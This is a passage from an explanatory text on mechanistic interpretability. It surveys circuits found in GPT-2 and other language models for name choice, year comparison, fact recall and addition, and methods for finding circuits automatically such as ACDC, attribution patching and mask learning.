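The 26 heads cannot do the task alone. Wang and colleagues left all 12 feed-forward layers intact when they tested the circuit, and did not analyse what those layers compute. In separate tests, removing the first feed-forward layer made the model prefer the wrong name. Removing any other single layer had little effect, but removing the other 11 together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the later layers are essential as a group. The figure of 1.1% counts only attention heads and does not measure how much feed-forward computation the task needs.

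The first sub-task is also largely unexplained. The name movers attend to names, but no class of heads specialises in recognising which tokens are names, and Wang and colleagues did not trace where that information comes from. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### When both names are repeated

If the model follows the three-step procedure, it should make more errors when both names occur twice, because discounting every repeated name leaves none to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so extra text alone was not the cause. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition, but the procedure does not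 explain how the model still chose the right name more than three quarters of the time.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on its own on similar sentences and found that it did better than the full model it was meant to explain (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

| Mentions of each name | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit |
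|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The test gives the circuit an unfair advantage over the full model. In the full model, heads detect repetition at both the second "Mary" and the second "John", and the S-inhibition head L8H6 splits its attention between the two. The circuit includes the detecting heads only at the second "John", because the original sentences had no second "Mary". Ablating everything else removes the competing signal, so the S-inhibition heads always discount the wrong answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject.

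They then searched for circuits on the longer sentences. The new circuits contained all the heads of the original circuit, with extra connections from the additional names. The heads therefore seem to have a broader use than the original sentences showed, but the original circuit's connections are too specific to explain the model's behaviour on the longer sentences.

### The object matters too

The circuit's output also differs from the model's on ordinary sentences with one repeated name. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the two output distributions on a million pairs of sentences, each with an ordinary sentence and a corrupted one. The KL divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64, and the worst cases often involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace. Part of the difference may be unrelated to the names, because the measure covers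 the whole vocabulary and the corrupted sentences could also contain different objects and places.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the choice between the two names by looking at the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit reproduced nearly all of the model's right answers but only about 15% of its wrong ones, usually choosing the right name instead.

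Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing parts of the circuit that would restore the model's errors. They added 63 pairs of a head and a position, and the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the model's right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors, so the circuit's larger size alone does not explain the improvement.

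In many of the newly reproduced errors, the added heads carried information about the object. This changed what the S-inhibition heads read at the repeated name, and the name movers then copied the wrong name. When Zhang and colleagues substituted information from a sentence about a snack, the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors. In a smaller group, first-layer heads changed how the model represented the right name, and the name movers retrieved it less strongly. Both mechanisms act through heads already in the circuit, which suggests that the original account was right about what those heads do but incomplete.

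In a 2026 audit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi also found that the object matters, but they used a stricter definition of success. Wang and colleagues counted a success when the right name scored higher than the wrong one, which happened 99.3% of the time. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model generate text and required the first word to be the right name, so a continuation such as "the" would fail even if the model ranked "Mary" far above "John". They report 79.7% accuracy on 300 prompts and describe the result as consistent with the earlier work, but it cannot be compared with the 99.3%. A lower score is expected under the stricter rule because the right name had an average probability of only 49% in the original study.

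Most of the failures involved one object, "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about it, but on only 19 of the other 255. The audit does not show whether the model chose the wrong name in those cases or continued with some other word, so "the keys" may have little effect on the choice between names. One learned feature, which an automatic description linked to cryptographic keys, was much more active on the failures. But removing it did not help, and accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the audit with five random sets of prompts, "the keys" always caused many failures, but this feature correlated most strongly with failure in only one set.

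### A model that needs only two heads

Mechanisms other than GPT-2 small's can also do the task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models without feed-forward layers on a symbolic version. Each sequence contained two names, a repeat of one of them, a marker and the answer. A one-layer model with a single head did no better than guessing between the two names, while a one-layer model with two heads was always right.

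The first head raises the scores of both names by similar amounts. The second raises the right name's score and lowers the wrong one's. Their outputs therefore add up for the right name and largely cancel for the wrong one, without separate stages for detecting, discounting and copying.

Adhikari suggests that circuits in models like GPT-2 may be more complicated because the same parts have to serve many tasks, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. The tiny model had only six names, always at fixed positions, and it trained on all 60 possible sequences, so its perfect score does not show that it could handle new ones. The experiment does show that a model can succeed at the task without using the steps in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Even training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different mechanisms. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu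 and colleagues, 2026), one head carried the answer in one such model and five carried it in another.

### The same heads in a task about colours

If every task had its own circuit, explaining a model would require a separate study for each task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the heads for choosing a name are also used in another task. They studied GPT-2 Medium, because GPT-2 small performed poorly on the second task, and first found that it has a similar circuit for choosing names. Its negative mover helped the model by attending to the second "John" and lowering that name's score, whereas negative movers in GPT-2 small reduce the model's confidence in "Mary".

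In the second task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model has to match the object in the question to its earlier mention and copy the right colour. Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads for each task. Of the 32 different heads this gave, 25 (78%) were important for both tasks. The exact overlap depends on this cutoff, and they note that there is no settled way to measure it.

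The two circuits use many of the same heads to detect repetition and copy the answer, but differ in the middle. For colours, three "content-gatherer" heads collect information about the object the question asks about and direct the copying heads towards its colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these heads from reading the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what random guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers had almost no effect.

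The inhibition heads from the name task are also active, but they attend to all three colours instead of just the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

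The intervention relied on knowing which colours were wrong, so the improved accuracy does not show that the model could have solved the task unaided. The effect on later heads is more informative. The copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as we would expect from the name circuit. This is good evidence that inhibition and copying work together in more than one task, although both tasks involve choosing one item from a short list in the prompt.

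## Circuits that need both: comparing numbers, recalling facts and adding

The circuit for choosing between Mary and John consists of attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward layers unexplained. They could still explain much of the task because the answer is already in the prompt and the model only has to copy it. The prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" contains no valid end year to copy. The city where the Space Needle stands and the answer to a sum are also missing from their prompts. These tasks need both attention heads and feed-forward layers, and researchers have traced what each does.

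### Comparing two years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about the war. The model splits a year such as 1732 into two tokens, so after "17" it has to predict only the last two digits, and anything above 32 makes sense. Because many answers are right, Hanna and colleagues replaced the logit difference with a probability difference. If the start year is $s$ and the model gives the two-digit year $y$ a probability of $p_y$, this is

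$$\sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%, on a scale from −100% to 100%. For the corrupted prompts, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. With these prompts, a part of the model that normally raises the probability of years after 32 raises the probability of all years after 01. That includes 02 to 32, which are wrong for a war that began in 1732.

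Path patching from the logits backwards led them to a circuit of seven heads and the last four feed-forward layers, numbered 8 to 11. It works at the final position:

1. Heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to "32" and write it into the residual stream. Their output raises the score of "32" itself, which is a wrong answer, so they deliver the number to compare and not the result.
2. Feed-forward layer 8 acts mainly through the feed-forward layers after it. Corrupting what it passes to them lowers performance by 39%, and corrupting its direct effect on the logits lowers it by 14%.
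3. Feed-forward layers 9 and 10 raise the years above 32. Layer 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them, which limits how long the war can last.

Several neurons together can make the comparison, but a single neuron can't, because its value vector is fixed and the right cutoff depends on the start year. Suppose one neuron responds to start years near 30 and raises the scores of all years above 30, and another responds to start years near 60 and raises the scores of all years above 60. For a start year of 45, both are half active, so years above 60 get the full boost and years from 31 to 60 get half. This is right except that 31 to 45 shouldn't be boosted. In layer 10, the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons together make a similarly rough comparison, and including more neurons makes it more precise.

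To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues let the original sentence reach the output only through the circuit's paths and used corrupted input everywhere else. The probability difference was 72.7%, or 89% of the full model's. When they corrupted only the circuit, the difference fell to −36.6%, so the model preferred wrong years. This test is stricter than the one for the Mary and John circuit, in which every feed-forward layer ran normally. It doesn't show how earlier layers prepare the start year, because the circuit's heads received their usual input.

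Other prompts show how general the circuit is.

| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| A war started in 1732 and ended in 17… | The circuit recovers 98.8% of performance |
| A price ranges from 1732 to 17… dollars | The circuit recovers 88.9% |
| A rising list of numbers ends with 1679, 1732, 17… | The circuit recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% with one more feed-forward layer and two more heads |
| A war ended in 1732 and started in 17… | The same circuit is active, and the model wrongly predicts later years |
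| 1732 is smaller than 17… | The model relies on other parts and predicts "32" |

The circuit transfers to new subject matter, but it also runs when the sentence calls for a smaller number and does not run in a plain statement about size. Hanna and colleagues place it between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The feed-forward layers may simply hold a table of which years come after which. The residual stream represents start years in numerical order, but removing the dimensions that carry this order barely changed performance.

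### Continuing numerals, number words and months

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, asked whether GPT-2 small uses the same parts for different kinds of ordered series. Their prompts contained four-step sequences of numerals, number words or months, mixed with other words. One example ends with "Grant was born in April. Madison was born in". They measured the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last item given (here, "May" minus "April"). They corrupted prompts by replacing the sequence with random items of the same type.

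The circuits for the three tasks share several heads. Removing any of the three below from a circuit lowered its performance considerably.

| Head | Proposed role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | Links neighbouring items that are in order | −33% | −34% | −73% |
| L7H11 | Brings this information to the last position | −42% | −45% | −45% |
| L9H1 | Attends to the most recent item | −35% | −28% | −43% |

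L4H4's behavior on a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order supports its label. The head attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral, whereas an earlier head, L1H5, linked items of the same type in any order.

Feed-forward layer 9 mattered most. Removing it reduced performance by more than 90%, and the logit lens usually showed the right next item only after this layer. Lan and colleagues conclude that the layer is mainly responsible for getting from "April" to "May". The evidence doesn't fully separate the layer's contribution from that of L9H1, a successor head that can also raise the next item's score directly. They suggest that the head strengthens the layer's answer or acts as a backup. Both parts also belong to the greater-than circuit, so GPT-2 small seems to use them for ordered quantities more generally.

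Lan and colleagues found heads with similar attention patterns in Llama-2-7B. When they removed all the heads they had found for one of the three tasks, the model failed on 98% to 100% of two-digit addition prompts, compared with 33% after removing random heads. This suggests that continuing a sequence and adding share parts, but removing heads that Llama needs for any kind of text would produce the same result.

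### Recalling a fact

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must store the landmark's location somewhere in its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL stores such facts using activation patching, which they call causal tracing. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle", and then restored the clean vector at one position and layer at a time.

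Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer-15 vector at the subject's last token regained 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs regained up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs regained only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues then restored a clean vector in an early layer but held the feed-forward layers at that token to their corrupted outputs. The restored vector lost its effect, so it seems to help only if feed-forward layers can process it. Holding the attention layers to their corrupted outputs did not remove the effect. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports the same contrast in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The exact layers are less certain, because Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in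 the middle layers depends on using noise.

This still leaves open how the model gets from everything it associates with the Space Needle to the one thing the prompt asks for. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. For "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple", they describe three steps:

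1. **Enrichment.** Early feed-forward layers add information about Beats Music at the last token of its name.
2. **Movement of the relation.** Attention carries information from "is owned by" to the final position.
3. **Extraction.** In later layers, heads at the final position attend to the enriched subject and pull out "Apple".

To test enrichment, they projected the subject's vector onto the vocabulary and checked how many of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share was about 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL and approached 50% in later layers. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

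To find the order of the other two steps, they blocked the final position from attending to chosen words over a range of layers. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this drop came from blocking them in earlier layers, even in prompts that put the relation first.

To find where extraction happens, Geva and colleagues looked for layers whose output at the final position had the right answer as its top token. At least one attention layer met this test on 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. In these cases the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads were selecting it, not just passing on the strongest signal. These rankings depend on projecting intermediate vectors onto the vocabulary, which is approximate,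 particularly in early layers.

### Several routes to the same fact

The three steps suggest a single chain, in which the model looks up the subject and then extracts the relevant fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that Pythia-2.8B instead adds up several weaker sources of evidence. For a prompt asking which country the Colosseum is in, they describe four:

- **Subject heads** attend to "Colosseum" and raise things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
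- **Relation heads** attend to "country" and raise the names of many countries.
- **Mixed heads** attend to both and do both jobs.
- **Feed-forward layers** at the final position raise many countries without favouring the right one.

Invented scores show why the sum works better than its parts.

| Source | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
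| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Only the mixed heads prefer "Italy" on their own, and then only by 1, but the total favours it by 3.

Chughtai and colleagues split each head's direct effect on the answer by the words the head attended to. They classed a head as a subject head if more than ten times as much of this effect came from the subject as from the relation, and as a relation head if the reverse was true. Subject heads extract the same facts whatever the question. For example, one still raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt asks about Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads barely change their output when the subject changes, and replacing their activations with those from other prompts did not lower performance on average.

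An experiment that only swaps one landmark for another would therefore miss the relation heads. Chughtai and colleagues similarly criticize the Mary and John study for not explaining how the model comes to predict a name at all. Their evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of facts, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten predictions.

The mechanism may also help explain why models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Enriching A and extracting B from it would not help the model get from B to A. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence indirect and suggestive.

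### Adding with many partial rules

Researchers agree fairly well on which parts of a model matter for arithmetic, but not on what the feed-forward layers compute. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 – 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, which represents each number up to 1,000 as one token. A few heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. From layer 16 onwards, the feed-forward layers at that position write the answer. A circuit of these parts reached a faithfulness of 0.96, based on the right answer's logit relative to the highest logit.

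Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were necessary for this, and many of them respond to simple numerical patterns. One neuron is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens for those numbers. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics", because no rule is enough to give the answer alone, but together they can identify it. For example, if three neurons favour results from 150 to 180, results from 140 to 165, and results ending in 8, only the right answer, 158, gets support from all three.

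An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy, initially 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

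Wrong answers had more matching neurons than right ones on average, but those neurons gave the correct token slightly less total support. The model's mistakes therefore do not come from a lack of applicable rules. The researchers defined the types of rule themselves and counted a match when the overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron most strongly and those that fit a rule exceeded 0.6, so a high match rate does not prove that the rules describe everything the neurons do.

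### Adding by turning a dial

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose something closer to an algorithm. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their account, the model represents a number $a$ as a point on a line and on four circles at once:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]^\top$$

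The matrix $C$ maps these nine values into the residual stream. A line and one circle would form an ordinary helix, which gives the representation its name. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a point.

To add two numbers, one adds their angles, as when turning the hand of a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same idea in a tiny transformer trained on modular addition, where totals start again from zero after reaching a ceiling. For 37 + 45, two of the circles give:

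| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 45 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | The answer ends in 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 162° | 295.2° | The last two digits are 82 |

The larger circle would be enough if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the smaller one. 82 and 182 fall at the same point on every circle, so the model needs the line to distinguish them.

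GPT-J seems to add in stages. Eleven heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into a token, with help from a few heads. When Kantamneni and Tegmark patched a fitted helix into the position of the first number, the logit of the right answer rose by up to 7.21. The model's actual vector raised it by 8.34, a general-purpose fit with the same number of dimensions by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect.

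They could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. It requires products, as in $\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$, but a neuron's input is a weighted sum. A nonlinear function can supply the product. For instance, a neuron that squared the sum of two cosines would give

$$(\cos u + \cos v)^2 = \cos^2 u + \cos^2 v + \cos(u+v) + \cos(u-v)$$

which contains the desired $\cos(u+v)$, and other neurons could cancel the remaining terms. *Assign and Add* (2026) found neuron inputs that closely matched this kind of sum of two cosines in a small transformer trained on modular addition. There, attention picked out the two numbers, and the head's OV matrix and the feed-forward layer added them. This makes the trigonometric step plausible in large models but doesn't show that they use it.

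### How far the two accounts conflict

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. A neuron that fires when the result ends in 8 implements one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, but a neuron that reads the circle with period 10 would be expected to fire in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs of important neurons in GPT-J repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Removing the neurons that match a prompt would hurt performance under either account.

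The accounts differ on whether the neurons work together to build a representation of the sum. Nikankin and colleagues describe largely independent rules that each slightly boost the correct token, and they regard periodic features as only part of the explanation. The staged processing in GPT-J favours Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, but they found weaker evidence for a helix of the sum in Llama 3.1 8B and allow that the method may be one of several. The helix also fits less well outside addition and subtraction. In multiplication by 1.5, the helix fit raised the correct answer's logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the general-purpose fit. Nikankin and colleagues' account covers all four operations, although about 45% of the neurons that matter for each operation are not important for any of the others.

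Later work on Llama 3.1 8B has found neurons that fit both descriptions. Arora and colleagues identified single neurons that track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit, or whether it is odd or even. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found 28 neurons in feed-forward layer 18 that are important for addition. These neurons fall into groups by period, and each group also writes to directions in the residual stream with the same period. The neurons are therefore more coordinated than a loose collection of rules, although each one still has a simple function.

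Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. With one exception, the neurons that mattered for adding months, weekdays or hours came from the same set. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) compares the set to a base-10 calculator that receives months as ordinary numbers. Six months after August would then be 8 + 6, or 14, which the model has to turn back into February. The tests left the other layers intact, so these neurons are one essential stage of addition, not a complete circuit.

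How a model adds probably also depends on its training and on how it splits numbers into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models that read a whole number as one token. A model that reads one digit at a time, such as Gemma 2 9B, needs a further way to combine digits. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small transformer on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer, and the model learned to represent the carried digit explicitly at those spaces. According to the paper, this does not contradict the findings on heuristics, because the training data of large general models never required them to learn systematic carrying.

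A circuit found with one wording of a problem may also not explain how the model handles another. Rai and colleagues searched for separate circuits on variants of the addition task in Llama 3.1 8B and tested each circuit on another variant. In three of five pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other variant, and in the remaining two only one did. The model therefore seems to reuse much of the mechanism across variants.

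### Do heads move information and feed-forward layers compute?

In comparing and adding, to a good first approximation, heads bring the numbers to the final position and feed-forward layers combine them there. In factual recall, much of the feed-forward work comes first. Early layers add information about the subject at the subject's own position, and heads then carry the result to the end of the prompt.

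The rule is less accurate about where models store knowledge. A head's OV matrix can turn one token into a related one, so a head can store facts as well as move them. Geva and colleagues examined cases where attention extracted the right answer. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked a token of the subject directly to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads held such links.

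Heads could even do some arithmetic. A head that attends equally to two numbers outputs the average of their transformed vectors. Along a direction that represents size, this average is half the sum of the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that models could add this way, but their preliminary results suggest that GPT-J's linear representation of numbers is too noisy for the method to be accurate.

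Heads can also determine which neurons become active. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied neurons in late layers of GPT-2 and Pythia that each promote one token. In GPT-2 Large, one head activates the neuron for "number" in rankings such as "number one", and another activates it in phrases such as "passport number". GPT-4 wrote descriptions of when each head was active and used them to classify new prompts. The average score was about 0.58 out of 1, better than a random baseline but too low to suggest that most heads have such clear roles.

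The roles of attention heads and feed-forward layers are harder to separate in the newest of these studies. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid is an acceptable answer. Across eight models, between 37% and 71% of answers that had been right for the ordinary question stayed the same after negation. The study then examined successful cases in four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. Some heads attended less to "Spain", which weakened their support for "Madrid", and others attended more to "the capital of", which kept the answer in the right category. Feed-forward neurons promoted a favoured alternative such as "Paris". In this task, selecting which information to move is part of the computation the heads perform. When they reduce the support for "Madrid"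 too little, the model repeats its original answer.

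## Automatic search for circuits

Wang and colleagues found the Mary and John circuit by hand, using the results of each round of path patching to choose the next. Conmy and colleagues divide this kind of work into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric. They then decide how finely to divide the model. Finally, they patch repeatedly to remove every connection the behaviour doesn't need. The third step is slow but mechanical, so it is the easiest to automate.

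GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges, and testing each one once takes a separate run for each prompt pair. Larger models take longer to search because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and each run is slower. Testing every combination of edges is infeasible, so every search method takes some shortcut.

### Removing one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), works much as a patient researcher would:

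1. It starts with the whole graph and goes through the components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one by one and replaces what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges that it removed earlier stay corrupted.
3. It compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the full model's, using KL divergence. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold, it removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge.

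On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. These edges covered all five component types in the published circuit.

ACDC needs about one run of the model per edge, although it can skip components that have already lost all their outgoing edges. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports between 3,401 and 19,940 runs per behaviour in GPT-2 small. The threshold has no natural value, and the order of the tests can change the result. If two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

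ACDC also tends to miss parts that work against the right answer. Removing a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so a search that preserves a high logit difference discards it. ACDC never recovered the negative heads in the Mary and John circuit when it used logit difference as its metric, and it recovered them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

### Estimating every edge from one gradient

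Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate. The gradient of a metric is the rate at which it changes when an activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every activation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies this rate by the change that patching would make:

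$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v\, m$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of the earlier part $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v\, m$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of the later part $v$ on the clean prompt. The researcher can score every edge in the model with two forward passes and one backward pass, and then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

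The formula assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the clean value and the corrupted one. An invented example shows how this assumption can fail. An edge carries a single number, which is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. As the number increases from 0, the logit difference rises by 1.6 per unit until the number reaches 2.5, then stays at 4 because a later part of the model has saturated.

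| Share of the way from corrupted to clean | Number carried | Logit difference | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1/5 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2/5 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 3/5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4/5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Patching the edge lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, an effect of −4. EAP uses only the last row and gives (0 − 5) × 0 = 0, so it would discard an edge that the whole behaviour depends on.

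EAP overestimates an edge's effect when the gradient is large at the clean value and shrinks further away. Syed and colleagues saw this in a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. EAP's scores were typically about twice the real effects and explained only 27% of their variation. Even so, EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to test the rest.

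Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced the saturation problem with a method called EAP-IG, for "integrated gradients". They blend the token embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in $n$ steps, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{n}(e - e')\right)$$

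The embeddings of the two prompts are $e$ and $e'$. If the number on the invented edge changes evenly with the blend, five steps give gradients of 1.6, 1.6, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.64, so the score is −3.2, much closer to the true −4. More steps would bring it closer, but five were enough in practice and took about five times as much computation as EAP.

EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, which EAP cannot use. On the clean prompt, the unmodified model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

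Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, and EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful on each. The gap was large for subject-verb agreement, where EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward layer too low, and most of the rest of the circuit depends on that edge. But on the Mary and John sentences, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while scores from real patching gave circuits above 0.8.

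Earlier studies evaluated search methods mainly by how many parts their circuits shared with circuits found by hand. EAP did well on that measure, but some of its circuits could not do the task on their own. Hanna and colleagues therefore recommend measuring faithfulness directly.

### Replacing the gradient with a relevance score

Relevance patching keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the replacement from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining neural networks. It starts from the output score and divides it among the parts that produced it, layer by layer, aiming to keep the total the same. In a transformer, this requires special rules:

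- For a neuron's nonlinear function, use the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.
- For layer normalisation, treat the divisor as a constant.
- For attention, treat the attention weights as constants.
- For a product of two terms, as in a gated neuron, give each term half the credit.

On the invented edge, the ratio at the clean value is 4/5 = 0.8, so the score is (0 − 5) × 0.8 = −4. This is exactly right, but only because the corrupted value is 0. If the corrupted value were 2, patching would lower the logit difference by only 0.8, but the score would be −2.4.

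Relevance patching needs the same number of passes as EAP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with real patching on 100 prompts of the Mary and John type. For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, estimates from EAP's node-level counterpart had a correlation of 0.006 with the real effects, compared with 0.956 for relevance patching. Arora and colleagues used relevance patching in their work on small circuits of neurons.

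The rule for attention holds attention weights constant, which can discard crucial information, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. The S-inhibition heads in the Mary and John circuit, for example, work by changing where the name movers attend, and the rule gives them no credit for this. The choice of method matters in practice, since Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and relevance patching often select quite different circuits for the same task.

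### Learning which edges to keep

Gradient methods score each edge as if it were the only one to change. Mask learning instead adjusts all the edges together. Each edge gets a mask value $w_e$ between 0 and 1, and the later part receives a mixture:

$$w_e\, z_u + (1 - w_e)\, z'_u$$

Optimisation changes only the masks and leaves the model's weights fixed. Its objective has one term that keeps the output close to the full model's and another that penalises every open edge. The strength of the penalty determines how small the circuit becomes.

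*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent versions. Edge Pruning, from 2024, replaces closed edges with corrupted or average values, as the other search methods do. DiscoGP, from 2025, replaces them with zero, so the circuit has to work without any background activity from the rest of the model. DiscoGP also adds a term that favours circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task.

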